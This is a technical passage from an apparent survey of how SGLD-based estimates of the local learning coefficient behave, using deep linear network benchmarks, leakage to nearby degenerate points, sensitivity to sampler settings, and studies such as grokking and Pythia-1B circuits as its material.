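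For networks without such formulas, a more exact sampler can serve as the reference. The public code repository *lambda_hat* (danmackinlay) sets up this comparison for networks with up to about 100,000 parameters, using the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo estimate as the "true" coefficient. Its documentation includes no results.

Such a benchmark can show whether SGLD reproduces the exact average over the localized posterior, but not whether that average equals λ(w*). In the two-region test, a perfect sampler would return about 0.34 at (1, 0.3), so the benchmark would count SGLD's value near 1/2 as an error even though it is closer to λ(w*). Detecting leakage requires a reference value from algebra or from a sampler confined to a region that excludes the neighbour.

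## Tests on deep linear networks

A deep linear network only multiplies weight matrices together, so it computes a function that a single matrix could compute. Many settings of its weights give the same overall matrix, and some are more degenerate than others. The local learning coefficient at each setting can be calculated algebraically, so deep linear networks provide known local values in models far larger than those of the previous section.

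### Where the exact values come from

Take a network with M layers, each d units wide, and weight matrices W₁, …, W_M. Suppose the true function multiplies the input by a d × d matrix B of rank r. Up to constants that do not affect λ, the excess loss is the sum of the squared entries of the error matrix:

K = ‖W_M ⋯ W₂ W₁ − B‖².

In 2024, Miki Aoyagi derived a long formula for the global coefficient of these networks, for layers of any width. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, showed that the coefficient equals half the codimension of the zero set (the dimension of the parameter space minus the dimension of the zero set). For a general loss, half the codimension is only an upper bound. In the running example, both axes have codimension 1, so the bound is 1/2, but the coefficient on the horizontal axis is 1/4.

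The local learning coefficient λ at a point of the zero set depends only on the ranks of the products of consecutive layers. Changing the basis between layers replaces W_i by P_i W_i P_{i−1}⁻¹, where the P_i are invertible matrices, and leaves λ unchanged. Two settings of the weights are related in this way exactly when every run of consecutive layers has a product of the same rank in both. These ranks therefore divide the zero set into finitely many classes, and λ is constant on each class.

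Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expected the local coefficient to be half the local codimension at every point, but they left the proof for later work. Hitchcock and Hoogland state this as a theorem and take their reference values from it. For layers of equal width, the theorem can be put in a short form that neither paper writes out:

λ = (1/4) [ 2r(2d − r) + (d − r)² + e₁² + … + e_M² ].

The whole product has rank r, so the layers together must remove d − r dimensions of the input, and e_i is the number removed at layer i. The e_i are whole numbers that sum to d − r, and their sum over any run of consecutive layers is at most d minus the rank of that run's product. Among all choices that meet these conditions, the formula for λ uses the one with the smallest sum of squares.

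The coefficient λ is thus lowest when the loss of rank can be spread evenly across all the layers. A layer of full rank must have e_i = 0, which shifts the loss of rank onto the other layers and raises λ.

### Two layers of size two

The smallest interesting case has two 2 × 2 layers and B = 0, so the zero set consists of the pairs with W₂W₁ = 0. *The main reasons for matrices multiplying to zero* (Koncki and Rimányi, 2025) lists three ways this can happen: W₁ = 0, W₂ = 0, or both matrices have rank at most one and W₂ maps every output of W₁ to zero. The codimensions are 4, 4 and 3, which gives local learning coefficients of 2, 2 and 3/2.

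These values are easy to check directly. If W₁ is invertible and W₂ = 0, the loss rises quadratically in the four entries of W₂ and stays at zero when W₁ changes. The loss therefore curves in four directions, so λ = 4/2 = 2.

If W₁ has rank one, a change of basis turns it into a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and c, where c = 0 at the point itself. Near W₂ = 0 the loss then behaves like

x₁² + x₂² + c² (y₁² + y₂²),

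where x and y are the two columns of W₂. The two x terms contribute 1/2 each. The remaining product has the exponent 1/2, because setting c to zero removes it whatever y is. The total is 3/2.

So an invertible W₁ and a W₁ of rank one have different coefficients, even with W₂ = 0 in both cases. The distance between two such points can be as small as one likes. Let σ be the smaller singular value of W₁, which is the least factor by which W₁ stretches any vector. The nearest matrix of rank one is exactly σ away. Here the gap between the coefficients is 1/2, so the rule for exact samples requires

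γσ² > log(nβ).

The exact average confirms this. (These figures, like the other calculations in this section that name no source, do not come from a published paper.) Write N for nβ, as before. For a fixed W₁ with singular values s₁ and s₂, the samples of W₂ are Gaussian, and N times the average excess loss is

2N s₁²/(2N s₁² + γ) + 2N s₂²/(2N s₂² + γ).

Each term is close to 1 unless its singular value is nearly zero. Integrating out W₂ also multiplies the weight of W₁ by 1/(2N s² + γ) for each singular value s, which favours small singular values.

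With N ≈ 72,400, σ = 1 and a much larger s₁, the estimate at the invertible point is 1.50 at γ = 1 and 1.99 at γ = 20. It reaches the halfway value of 1.75 at γ ≈ 11.5, close to the rule's value of 11.2. The agreement is better than in the running example because the constants happen to nearly cancel at this distance.

### The accuracy test of 2024

Furman and Lau reported the first large test on these networks, which the later paper by Lau and colleagues also includes. They built 545 random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about 1,000 to about 100 million parameters, with 54 networks in the largest class. They drew the weights from a normal distribution and, with probability one half, reduced each matrix to a random rank. They used each resulting network as the true function and started SGLD from its weights.

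The estimates were close to the values from Aoyagi's formula in every size class. They stayed close when the starting point came from training with stochastic gradient descent instead. This was a considerable advance on the 2023 tests, which used very small models.

But these were random minima, where the global coefficient is only a lower bound on the local one. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but were not certain.

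How close the local and global values are depends on the ranks. If B has the largest rank that the narrowest layer allows, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that the zero set is smooth and connected. The coefficient is then the same everywhere on the set, so the comparison is exact and leakage is impossible. But in a two-layer network whose layers all have width d, if one matrix has rank d and the other rank d/2, the local value is d²/2 and the global value is only about 6% lower. Close agreement with the formula therefore can't rule leakage out.

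### Special and generic points

Hitchcock and Hoogland designed their benchmark, first released in 2025 and since revised, to remove this ambiguity. They generate two kinds of optimal weights.

At "special" points, every partial product has rank r, the lowest rank that the true function permits. These are the most degenerate points of the zero set, and their local learning coefficient equals the global learning coefficient. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested these points in four classes of network, with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters.

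At "generic" points, each layer gets its own random rank between 1 and d, and its rows and columns are shuffled. This construction fixes the ranks of all the partial products, which determine the local learning coefficient. On average these points are less degenerate. The networks have two to five layers, widths of 5 to 50 and at most about 10,000 parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland also generated special points in networks of this size for the direct comparison.

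In both cases they then applied a random change of basis, which makes the weights look less artificial without changing λ. They generated 100 learning problems and set n = 10⁶, T = 50,000, γ = 1, β = 1/log n and a batch size of 500. Each estimate came from a single chain, with the first 90% discarded.

They compared five samplers:

- plain SGLD
- SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, the variant with a separate step size for each weight
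- an Adam-like version, which also averages the gradient over recent steps
- SGHMC (stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo), which gives the chain momentum and friction
- SGNHT (the stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat), which has momentum too and adjusts the friction as it runs.

In the small networks, plain SGLD estimated the coefficient accurately at generic points but consistently underestimated it at special ones. Larger steps hardly helped at the special points and made more runs fail numerically. The RMSProp and Adam-like samplers systematically overestimated the coefficient at generic points, with little or no overestimation at special points. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall across the two kinds of point. For all five samplers, the estimates varied more at special points than at generic ones.

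The low SGLD estimates at special points can't come from leakage, because no point in the zero set is more degenerate. Slow sampling is a more likely cause. After a change of basis, each layer at a special point has an identity block of size r and a block of zeros. If only the zero blocks change, the loss grows as the square of a product of M small matrices, so its lowest-order term has degree 2M in the distance from the point. A chain therefore has to move some distance before the loss rises noticeably. The RMSProp sampler takes larger steps where gradients are small, which would help it here.

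Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates at generic points. One possible cause is a drift term missing from their pseudocode for both adaptive samplers. An exact Langevin sampler needs this extra term when the step size depends on the current position. In one dimension, omitting it multiplies the sampled density by the inverse of the step size, which gives extra weight to places with large gradients, where the loss tends to be higher. The same bias might exist at special points but be offset by slow sampling. This explanation remains a guess, because both samplers average the squared gradients over many steps, which weakens the effect.

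In larger networks, where only special points were feasible to test, the ranking of the samplers changed. In the 10-million-parameter class, every sampler reached an average error of zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam-like samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and had a better combination of bias and variance. Their advantage was smaller at 100 million parameters and less clear at 100,000. Nobody knows whether they would also do better at generic points in networks this large.

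RMSProp also makes it easier to notice when the step size is too large, because its estimates then come out orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of d/2, where d is the number of parameters. The Adam-like sampler degrades gradually, without an obvious warning. Hitchcock and Hoogland saw similar stability when they applied RMSProp to attention heads in a four-layer language model, though there are no true values to check against there.

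### Whether the estimates come out in the right order

Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured an order preservation rate, the share of all pairs of estimates within a size class in which the point with the higher true coefficient received the higher estimate. In the larger classes, the RMSProp and Adam-like samplers preserved the order over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. They also ordered the points well at some step sizes that were too small to give accurate estimates.

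This is a lenient test of whether an estimator ranks coefficients correctly, though, because each learning problem is a separate network, and widths in the largest class run from 500 to 3,000. The coefficient grows roughly as the square of the width, so by the formula above the true values at special points can differ by a factor of more than 60. An estimator with errors of 20% would still order most such pairs correctly. Values within a single network differ much less. The lowest local value is at most 25% below the highest for two layers, and at most 40% below for five.

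The ordering results also compare only the most degenerate point of each network, so they don't test whether an estimator can rank a less degenerate point above a more degenerate one nearby.

### How much leakage the benchmark could have revealed

Leakage would have lowered the estimates at generic points. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate there and those of the two adaptive samplers were too high, so the results show no sign of large leakage. These results are the best published evidence that SGLD can recover a local value above the global one, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because at most generic points leakage could have changed the estimate only a little.

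For two-layer networks, the formula shows how often the local learning coefficient equals the global one. Suppose the two matrices have ranks xd and yd, where x and y are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In a wide network, random shuffling gives the product a rank of about xyd. The two layers can share the loss of rank evenly if x(2 − y) and y(2 − x) are both at most 1, which happens with probability 2 log 2 − 1, or about 39%. The benchmark counts these points as generic, but their local value equals the global one, so no nearby parameters have a lower value that could leak into the estimate.

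At the other 61%, the global value is lower, but only by about 4% on average, so complete leakage would shift the estimates by only that much. An error this small is hard to see on a plot of estimates against true values, especially when the values cover a wide range.

Deeper networks can have larger gaps. But a gap near the maximum of 40% requires five layers, four of them with nearly full rank, and randomly chosen ranks seldom produce that arrangement.

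The choice of step size weakens the evidence further. For each sampler, Hitchcock and Hoogland used the step size with the best average accuracy, which they could identify only because they knew the true coefficients. Nobody could tune the sampler this way on a real network. A larger step also raises the estimate through numerical error, so this procedure could pick a step size whose upward error cancels a small amount of leakage.

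If there was no leakage, the localization strength was probably not the reason. The change of basis keeps every nonzero singular value of every weight matrix between about 0.37 and 2.7. So in a two-layer network whose local learning coefficient is above the global one, the nearest more degenerate point is between 0.37 and 2.7 away. Coefficients in these networks differ by at least 1/2, so with γ = 1 and N ≈ 72,400, the rule for exact samples requires a distance of more than 3.3 to avoid leakage, and exact sampling should have leaked at all of these points.

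The chains were too short for noise alone to carry them to a neighbouring parameter. With ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷, the step size that Furman and Lau used for networks of this size, noise moves a flat coordinate by about 0.16 over 50,000 steps. The drift toward wider valleys could still have taken some chains as far as a neighbour, but one can't tell whether it did without runs at several chain lengths.

Deep linear networks also lack one form of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that these networks do not show how degenerate a model can become, because their λ always equals half the local codimension. In the running example, the two axes have the same dimension and differ only in how slowly the loss rises beside them. That can't happen in a deep linear network, where a more degenerate neighbour always belongs to a higher-dimensional part of the zero set. A sampler that handled every deep linear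 network correctly might therefore still fail on w₁² w₂⁴.

### The experiment that is missing

Deep linear networks make it fairly easy to test for leakage directly, because the experimenter can take two known points in one network and set the distance between them. The test should vary γ, nβ and T separately, with a step size chosen without looking at the answer.

A test could use two layers of width 10 and B = 0, with W₂ set to zero and W₁ given five singular values equal to σ and five much larger ones. The true coefficient is 50 for every σ > 0 and 37.5 for σ = 0. A point with σ > 0 is σ√5 away from the point with σ = 0, and the 25% gap between their coefficients is large enough to see.

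The two-region rule predicts when exact samples should lose each small singular value. Setting j of these values to zero lowers the coefficient by j(10 − j)/2 and lowers the exponent of the Gaussian by jγσ²/2. The first one set to zero lowers the coefficient the most, by 4.5, and the last by only 0.5. At N ≈ 72,400, ignoring the constants, the samples should lose the first singular value when γσ² falls below about 101, and the others near 78, 56, 34 and 11. As γ decreases, the estimate should fall in stages from 50 to 37.5. A user following the published settings would have γ = 1 and σ = 1, where the estimate should be close to 37.5.

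The crossing-time calculation for widening valleys gives roughly 200,000 steps for a single singular value to go from 1 to zero when ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷. At γ = 1, the estimate should therefore still be near 50 after a run of 50,000 steps, but not after a much longer run. If it stayed at 50 however long the chain ran, the account of leakage given here would be wrong.

The design also separates leakage from other sampling errors, because each SGLD estimate can be compared with both the true local value and the exact average over the localized posterior, which is what a perfect sampler would return. For a fixed W₁, the average over W₂ has a closed form, as in the 2 × 2 case, so the experimenter only has to sample W₁ to get this exact average.

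It should be possible to test larger networks too. Hitchcock and Hoogland stopped at about 10,000 parameters for generic points because their method lists every maximal pattern of ranks above the given one, and the number of such patterns grows quickly. When the layers have equal widths, λ can be computed without this list by minimizing a sum of squares under linear constraints, with one unknown per layer. A computer can do this quickly even for forty layers.

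No one seems to have published such an experiment. The closest work varies some of the same quantities but lacks a pair of known values. Ji and colleagues, whose chains drifted so far under standard localization, also ran chains with γ = 10⁶ and a smaller step size. The median displacement at the end of a chain fell from 4.76 to 0.078 times the typical size of a weight. They also ran a control without the loss gradient, which shows how far noise and the pull toward w* alone would move the chain. But no true coefficients are available for their language model. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* tests the losses u² and u²v², whose coefficients are known, but neither test starts from a less degenerate point with a more degenerate one nearby.

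## Comparing points within one trained network

In a deep linear network, an experimenter can calculate the local learning coefficient at two points and measure the distance between them. In most trained networks, nobody knows the coefficients or how far away the nearest more degenerate point is. The rule for exact samples depends on both, since it requires γ to exceed 2(λ₁ − λ₂) log(nβ)/b², where b is the distance. If the coefficients could differ by anything from 1 to 100 and the distance could be anything from 0.1 to 10, the required γ ranges over a factor of a million.

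Trained weights also may not sit at a minimum of the population loss, and this can shift the estimate. Suppose the chain settles around a nearby minimum whose loss is lower than the starting loss by δ. The estimate is then roughly

λ − nβδ,

where λ is the coefficient at that minimum. (Like the other calculations in this section that name no source, this one does not come from a published paper.) At nβ = 1,000, a δ of 0.01 lowers the estimate by 10. Two checkpoints can therefore get different estimates simply because training was closer to finished at one of them.

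### Which points researchers compare

Most published comparisons are between checkpoints of one training run or between the end points of different runs. Comparisons of two nearby zero-loss points in one network are much rarer and are the most vulnerable to leakage.

Elliott and colleagues trained 25 networks to steer a mouse to cheese on a grid and compared checkpoints from training. Most runs passed through three phases. The mouse first moves up or left at random, then heads for the top-left corner, where the cheese often is, and finally goes straight to the cheese wherever it is. The local learning coefficient estimates averaged 28, 126 and 329 in these phases, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. All estimates used γ = 200, nβ = 1,000 and 6,000 steps per chain.

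Leakage between phases probably did not produce this rise. The length of the weight vector grew during training, within a range of 70 to 77, so a run that covers this whole range moves at least 7. By the rule for exact samples, γ = 200 excludes a neighbour that far away unless its coefficient is lower by more than about 700. The phases also differ in regret, the reward that a policy gives up compared with the best policy, so samples from the last phase would be penalised for drifting back to a simpler policy.

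End points of different runs are usually much farther apart. Two networks with weight vectors of length 75 that point in unrelated directions are about 106 apart, so a chain that starts at one is unlikely to reach the other. But each end point has its own unknown neighbours, which may affect the two estimates by different amounts.

The closest published cases of nearby zero-loss points come from the same grid experiment. In the last phase of every run, the estimate gradually fell while the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as training moving to simpler representations of the same policy. The checkpoints in this phase may be close together, and at a distance of 1, γ = 200 keeps the sampler away from a neighbour with a lower coefficient only if the difference is less than about 14. A change in curvature could have caused the decline. Leakage could only have made it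 look smaller, because it would have lowered the earlier estimates toward the later ones.

Elliott and colleagues also repeated the estimates with the cheese always in the corner. Under that loss, the policies of the last two phases both have zero regret, so their weights belong to the same zero set. The transition between them often still appeared as a spike or a sudden change of slope in the estimate, but the estimates varied much more, both within and between runs. Elliott and colleagues suggest that better sampler settings might reduce this variation. Leakage is another possible cause, because a difference in regret no longer keeps the samples in one phase. Running chains of several lengths from the same checkpoints would help distinguish these explanations.

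Lau and colleagues tested whether the estimator gives equal values at points with equal local learning coefficients. In a small ReLU network, they multiplied one layer's weights by a factor and divided the next layer's by the same factor, which leaves the network's function and its coefficient unchanged. The estimate stayed constant as the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude, but only when they used a separate step size for each layer, set by hand from the known factor.

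Cullen and colleagues study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and generalises only much later. Over 100 runs of networks with 1,024 hidden units learning addition modulo 53, the average estimate of the local learning coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen data improved, while training accuracy barely changed. They conclude that training moved from a less degenerate memorising solution to a more degenerate generalising one.

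Their exact formulas do not confirm that order. For a network of this size, they give a coefficient of 80,896 for a generalising solution in which every hidden unit is distinct, and at most 27,136 for a memorising one. These numbers are not comparable, because the memorising value is calculated with the hidden layer frozen and includes only the output weights. A generalising solution with many duplicate units would have a lower coefficient, but knowing whether the estimates should fall would require counting those units.

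### One sampler setting for every checkpoint

The ResNet18 study by Lau and colleagues shows how such comparisons usually work. They trained this image classifier on the CIFAR10 dataset, varying the learning rate, batch size or momentum one at a time, with five random seeds for each value. For each set of experiments, they chose the sampler settings in a single calibration run and used them at every checkpoint of every run in the set, so that the estimates would be comparable.

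Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all led to lower estimates of the local learning coefficient and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not have revealed these differences. Stronger L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, also lowered the estimate.

The pattern is consistent, but it may not be caused by λ. With 50,000 training images, β = 1/log n, and a chain of 3,000 steps at ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷, only directions whose curvature is well above 0.36 contribute fully to the estimate. If a higher learning rate leads to flatter minima, more directions fall below that level and the estimate drops even if λ stays the same. The regularization result is harder to explain this way. ResNet18 normalizes its activations, so shrinking most of its weights leaves its output unchanged but increases the loss's curvature around them. Smaller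 weights alone should therefore have raised the estimate.

Estimates from different sets of experiments are not on the same scale. Noise moves a flat coordinate by about 0.024 in the learning-rate experiments but by 0.010 in the regularization experiments, which used smaller steps and shorter chains.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) follows a similar procedure for a related quantity. It sweeps the step size, nβ and γ at several checkpoints, selects one combination and uses it at all checkpoints. It leaves the robustness of this selection to future work.

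Using the same Gaussian, temperature and step size at every point removes one source of differences between estimates. The bias can still differ because it depends on the loss around each point. In the running example, a shared γ that is too weak makes the estimates at (0, 1) and (1, 0) almost equal, and one that is too strong exaggerates the ratio between them. Chain dynamics can add to the problem. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that in deep linear networks, plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at typical points but underestimated at the most degenerate ones.

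Lau and colleagues noticed a related problem in their deep linear networks. They used one step size for each size class of network, and the acceptance rate they use to detect numerical error varied widely between networks. They attribute the variation to differences in local geometry and warn that a low rate may mean a poor estimate. Tuning the sampler separately at each point would reduce the numerical error, but the estimates would no longer be at the same scale.

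Curvature can change a great deal within one training run. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues measured the curvature around each of 144 components (the attention heads and the feed-forward blocks) at 154 checkpoints. The total curvature of every component fell during training, typically by a factor of 9.4, and rose again late. A direction whose curvature starts at three times the threshold γ/(nβ) initially contributes 0.375 to the estimate, but only 0.12 after a 9.4-fold fall. An estimate built from such directions would drop by two thirds with no change in λ.

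### How strongly the estimate depends on the settings

Cullen and colleagues estimated the coefficient of one trained network repeatedly, changing only γ and the step size. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude. At each step size, they found a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate. They advise against exact comparisons with theoretical values and keep the sampler settings fixed whenever they compare estimates.

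They attribute the line to volume, which grows exponentially as the sampler becomes less localized. This explanation is incomplete because the estimate measures how quickly the total weight of the localized posterior shrinks as nβ grows, not the volume itself. In a flat direction, the Gaussian contributes a factor proportional to 1/√γ to that weight. This factor doesn't depend on nβ, so a flat direction adds nothing to the estimate at any γ.

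A wide spread of curvatures is a more likely cause. As γ rises, the threshold γ/(nβ) exceeds more of the curvatures, and the corresponding directions largely stop contributing to the estimate. If the curvatures span many orders of magnitude, the estimate falls along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes.

Ji and colleagues found such a spread in Pythia-1B. They calculated the quadratic part of the estimate from the curvatures, without a sampler, measuring each weight in units of its typical size. This part depends only on the ratio nβ/γ. It grew roughly as the ratio to the power 0.6 between ratios of 10,000 and 1,000,000, so a tenfold rise in γ within that range cuts it to about a quarter. They saw no plateau, because no gap in the curvatures separates constrained directions from free ones.

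Chain length provides a test of this explanation on the grokking network. At the baseline settings of Cullen and colleagues (ε = 10⁻⁴ and 700 steps), the chain's length limits its spread more than γ does when γ is below about 14. The line should therefore flatten below that value. If it stays straight, something other than the spread of curvatures must be responsible.

If each point's estimate follows a straight line against γ on log-log axes, the order of two estimates is the same at every γ only if their slopes are equal. Suppose the slopes are −0.6 and −0.8, so that a tenfold rise in γ divides the first estimate by 4 and the second by 6.3. If the second estimate starts out 20% higher, the order reverses once γ has grown by a factor of 2.5. The slopes depend on how the curvatures are distributed around each point, and a researcher can't determine them by measuring at only one γ.

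Sampler settings also vary within single studies. Lakkapragada, who also studied grokking, used step sizes from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³, chains of 400 to 2,000 steps and γ = 1 or 5. Depending on the settings, the samples' spread along a flat direction ranges from 0.14 to 0.93, so estimates from different experiments in the study reflect different scales.

Comparison with an independent measurement can help in choosing γ. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses the same kind of sampling to predict how removing a training example would change the loss. It sweeps γ from 0.01 to 1,000,000 on a small deep linear network and compares the predictions with actual retraining. The predictions matched best at γ = 5,000, far above the range of 1 to 10 that Lau and colleagues recommend for troublesome runs. The best γ for predicting influence may not be the best for estimating λ, but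 the sweep shows that a default can be far from the value that best matches retraining.

### Negative estimates

An estimate becomes negative when the chains reach lower loss than at the starting point. Ji and colleagues applied standard settings to Pythia-1B on a bracket-matching task, using γ = 100, 160 steps, two step sizes and two temperatures. Each combination of step size and temperature gave negative estimates in 21 to 24 of the 24 cases. At the smaller step size, the median estimate was −172 with nβ = 636 and −544 with nβ = 1,700.

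Pythia-1B was not at a minimum for this task, so the chains effectively continued its training. In the full model at the last checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets fell from 1.38 to 0.81 over the chain at nβ = 636. The localizing pull had little effect, because at γ = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁵ it reduces the variance along a flat direction by only about 8% over 160 steps.

A larger γ, one of the remedies that Lau and colleagues suggest, does not always make the estimate positive. If the loss has gradient g at the starting point and curvatures h_i, then for very large γ the exact average is about

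(nβ/γ) (½ Σ h_i − nβ ‖g‖²).

Raising γ further shrinks the expression toward zero but does not change its sign. The expression is positive only if the curvatures add up to more than 2nβ‖g‖². This can happen when the loss slopes down mainly along shallow directions. A large γ prevents the samples from following those directions, but it also removes them from the count.

A large γ can also hide real differences. Suppose one minimum has 100 directions of curvature 1 and another has 50 directions of curvature 2, with all other directions flat. The true coefficients are 50 and 25. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, the estimates are close to these values. With γ = 100,000, they are 0.495 and 0.490, because they depend almost entirely on the total curvature, which is the same for both minima. Ji and colleagues calculated that γ would have to be about 700,000 to hold Pythia's weights within about 5% of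 their typical size. They report that the loss gradient is negligible at that strength.

One solution is to replace the error on the data with a loss that measures how far the perturbed model's predictions differ from the checkpoint's. The checkpoint is then an exact minimum, so estimates cannot be negative. But each checkpoint now has its own loss function, so comparing checkpoints no longer compares two points on the same loss landscape.

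Discarding negative estimates, as Lau and colleagues did by hand for ResNet18, can also distort a comparison. Estimates are lower at more degenerate points, so random variation makes them negative more often. For example, if estimates with a standard deviation of 10 average 5 at one point and 20 at another, dropping the negative ones raises the averages to about 10 and 20.6. Lau and colleagues say that negative estimates were too rare to change their curves.

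### Whether the estimate tracks the formation of circuits

Some researchers use the estimate to detect when a network forms a circuit, a group of components that together carry out a computation. One critic argued in 2026 that the estimate is too noisy for this. Only about a quarter of 20 runs of a toy model of superposition showed a clean jump in the model's structure. The estimate was higher at those jumps than at random points in the same runs. But it drifted about three times as much in a setting where no jump occurs, which suggests that drift alone is weak evidence that a circuit has formed.

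That comparison may itself be confounded because both cases used the same sampler settings. In the case without a jump, 70% of the inputs were active instead of 30%, and more active inputs make the loss more sharply curved. The sharper curvature alone could account for part of the larger drift.

Results from Pythia-1B support the critic's main point, though. Ji and colleagues compared SGLD estimates for each component with how well the model represented the distance to the last unmatched bracket. The two had a median correlation of 0.75 over all of training, but only 0.05 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints. Both grew during training, but the estimate did not show when the representation improved.

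These chains had moved far from the trained weights, so Ji and colleagues also counted the constrained directions close to each checkpoint. Changes in this count correlated with changes in a component's effect on the output at 0.47 for components outside the bracket circuit, but only 0.09 for those in it. They conclude that a circuit component gains influence mostly along directions that the data already constrain. If so, even a perfect estimate of λ could miss a circuit growing stronger, because λ does not depend on how steeply the loss rises along a constrained direction.

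Elliott and colleagues had more success detecting large changes in behaviour, since their estimates rose sharply when the policy changed. But the estimates later fell while the policy stayed nearly constant, so a change in the estimate does not by itself mean that behaviour has changed.

### Checks on a reported difference

A researcher who finds different estimates at two points can sweep γ at both and look for a plateau. This works only if the chains are long enough for γ to affect the estimate. With the ResNet18 settings, γ has to be about 1,700 to have an effect, so a sweep from 1 to 100 would give a flat line regardless of the loss. Even with exact samples, a plateau can be at the wrong value. In the running example, the estimate at (0, 1) has one plateau at 1/4 and another at 1/2, and a sweep has to cover both to reveal the leakage. The lack of a plateau does not prove leakage, because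 the spread of curvatures in Pythia-1B prevents a plateau even without leakage.

Chain length needs to be varied separately. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* treats the localization width as the scale of the measurement and uses chain length only to check consistency. This is valid only when the chains are much longer than the relaxation time. If lengthening the chains lowers the estimate at one point but not at the other, leakage at the first point is a likely reason. An estimate that stays stable as the chains get longer does not rule out a neighbouring region behind a barrier that would take far longer to cross.

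A ranking of components can be stable without describing the neighbourhood of the trained weights. When Ji and colleagues averaged only the last 60 draws instead of the whole chain, estimates above 0.1 typically rose by a factor of 1.9, while the ranking stayed almost the same (a correlation of 0.994). But the ranking did not describe that neighbourhood, because the chains had moved too far from the trained weights.

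For this reason, researchers should record how far the chains travel and how the model changes along the way. In the same experiments, sampling from the last checkpoint raised the full model's loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 of a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. If chains from every checkpoint end at about the same high loss, the estimate mostly measures the starting loss. Across all checkpoints, the full-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the starting loss, but the correlation was much weaker after step 2,000. Elliott and colleagues ruled out a similar problem by showing that their estimates were not a linear function of regret.

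Projecting the displacement of a chain started at A onto the line from A to B shows whether the chain has moved toward B, which total distance does not. If the projection stays near zero, the chain has not reached B, so B did not cause the low estimate. The chain may still have reached another, unidentified degenerate region.

Starting one chain at A and another at B tests whether the estimate depends on the starting point. Both chains should have the Gaussian centred at A, so that they sample the same distribution. If their averages differ, at least one chain has not reached equilibrium, and the estimate at A may change in a longer run. If their averages agree and each chain visits both regions, the estimate at A includes samples from the region around B. Agreement alone does not show this, because the Gaussian may have pulled the chain started at B back to A. Ji and colleagues applied strict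 agreement tests to four chains per estimate, using a sampler that corrects numerical error. Only 405 of 630 pairs of estimates passed, and the failures were concentrated at low temperatures and wide localization.

A difference between estimates is worth reporting only if its sign stays the same across the sweeps of γ and chain length, and its size exceeds the variation between chains. A difference in curvature could meet both conditions even if the coefficients are equal, because the sharper minimum gets the higher estimate at every γ until the threshold falls below the curvatures at both points. Calculating the quadratic part separately, as Ji and colleagues do, shows how much of a difference comes from curvature. When they kept the samples where Pythia-1B's predictions hardly change, the next correction was typically only 0.03% of the estimate at nβ/γ = 10,000, so at that scale a difference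 between two such estimates is almost entirely a difference in curvature.
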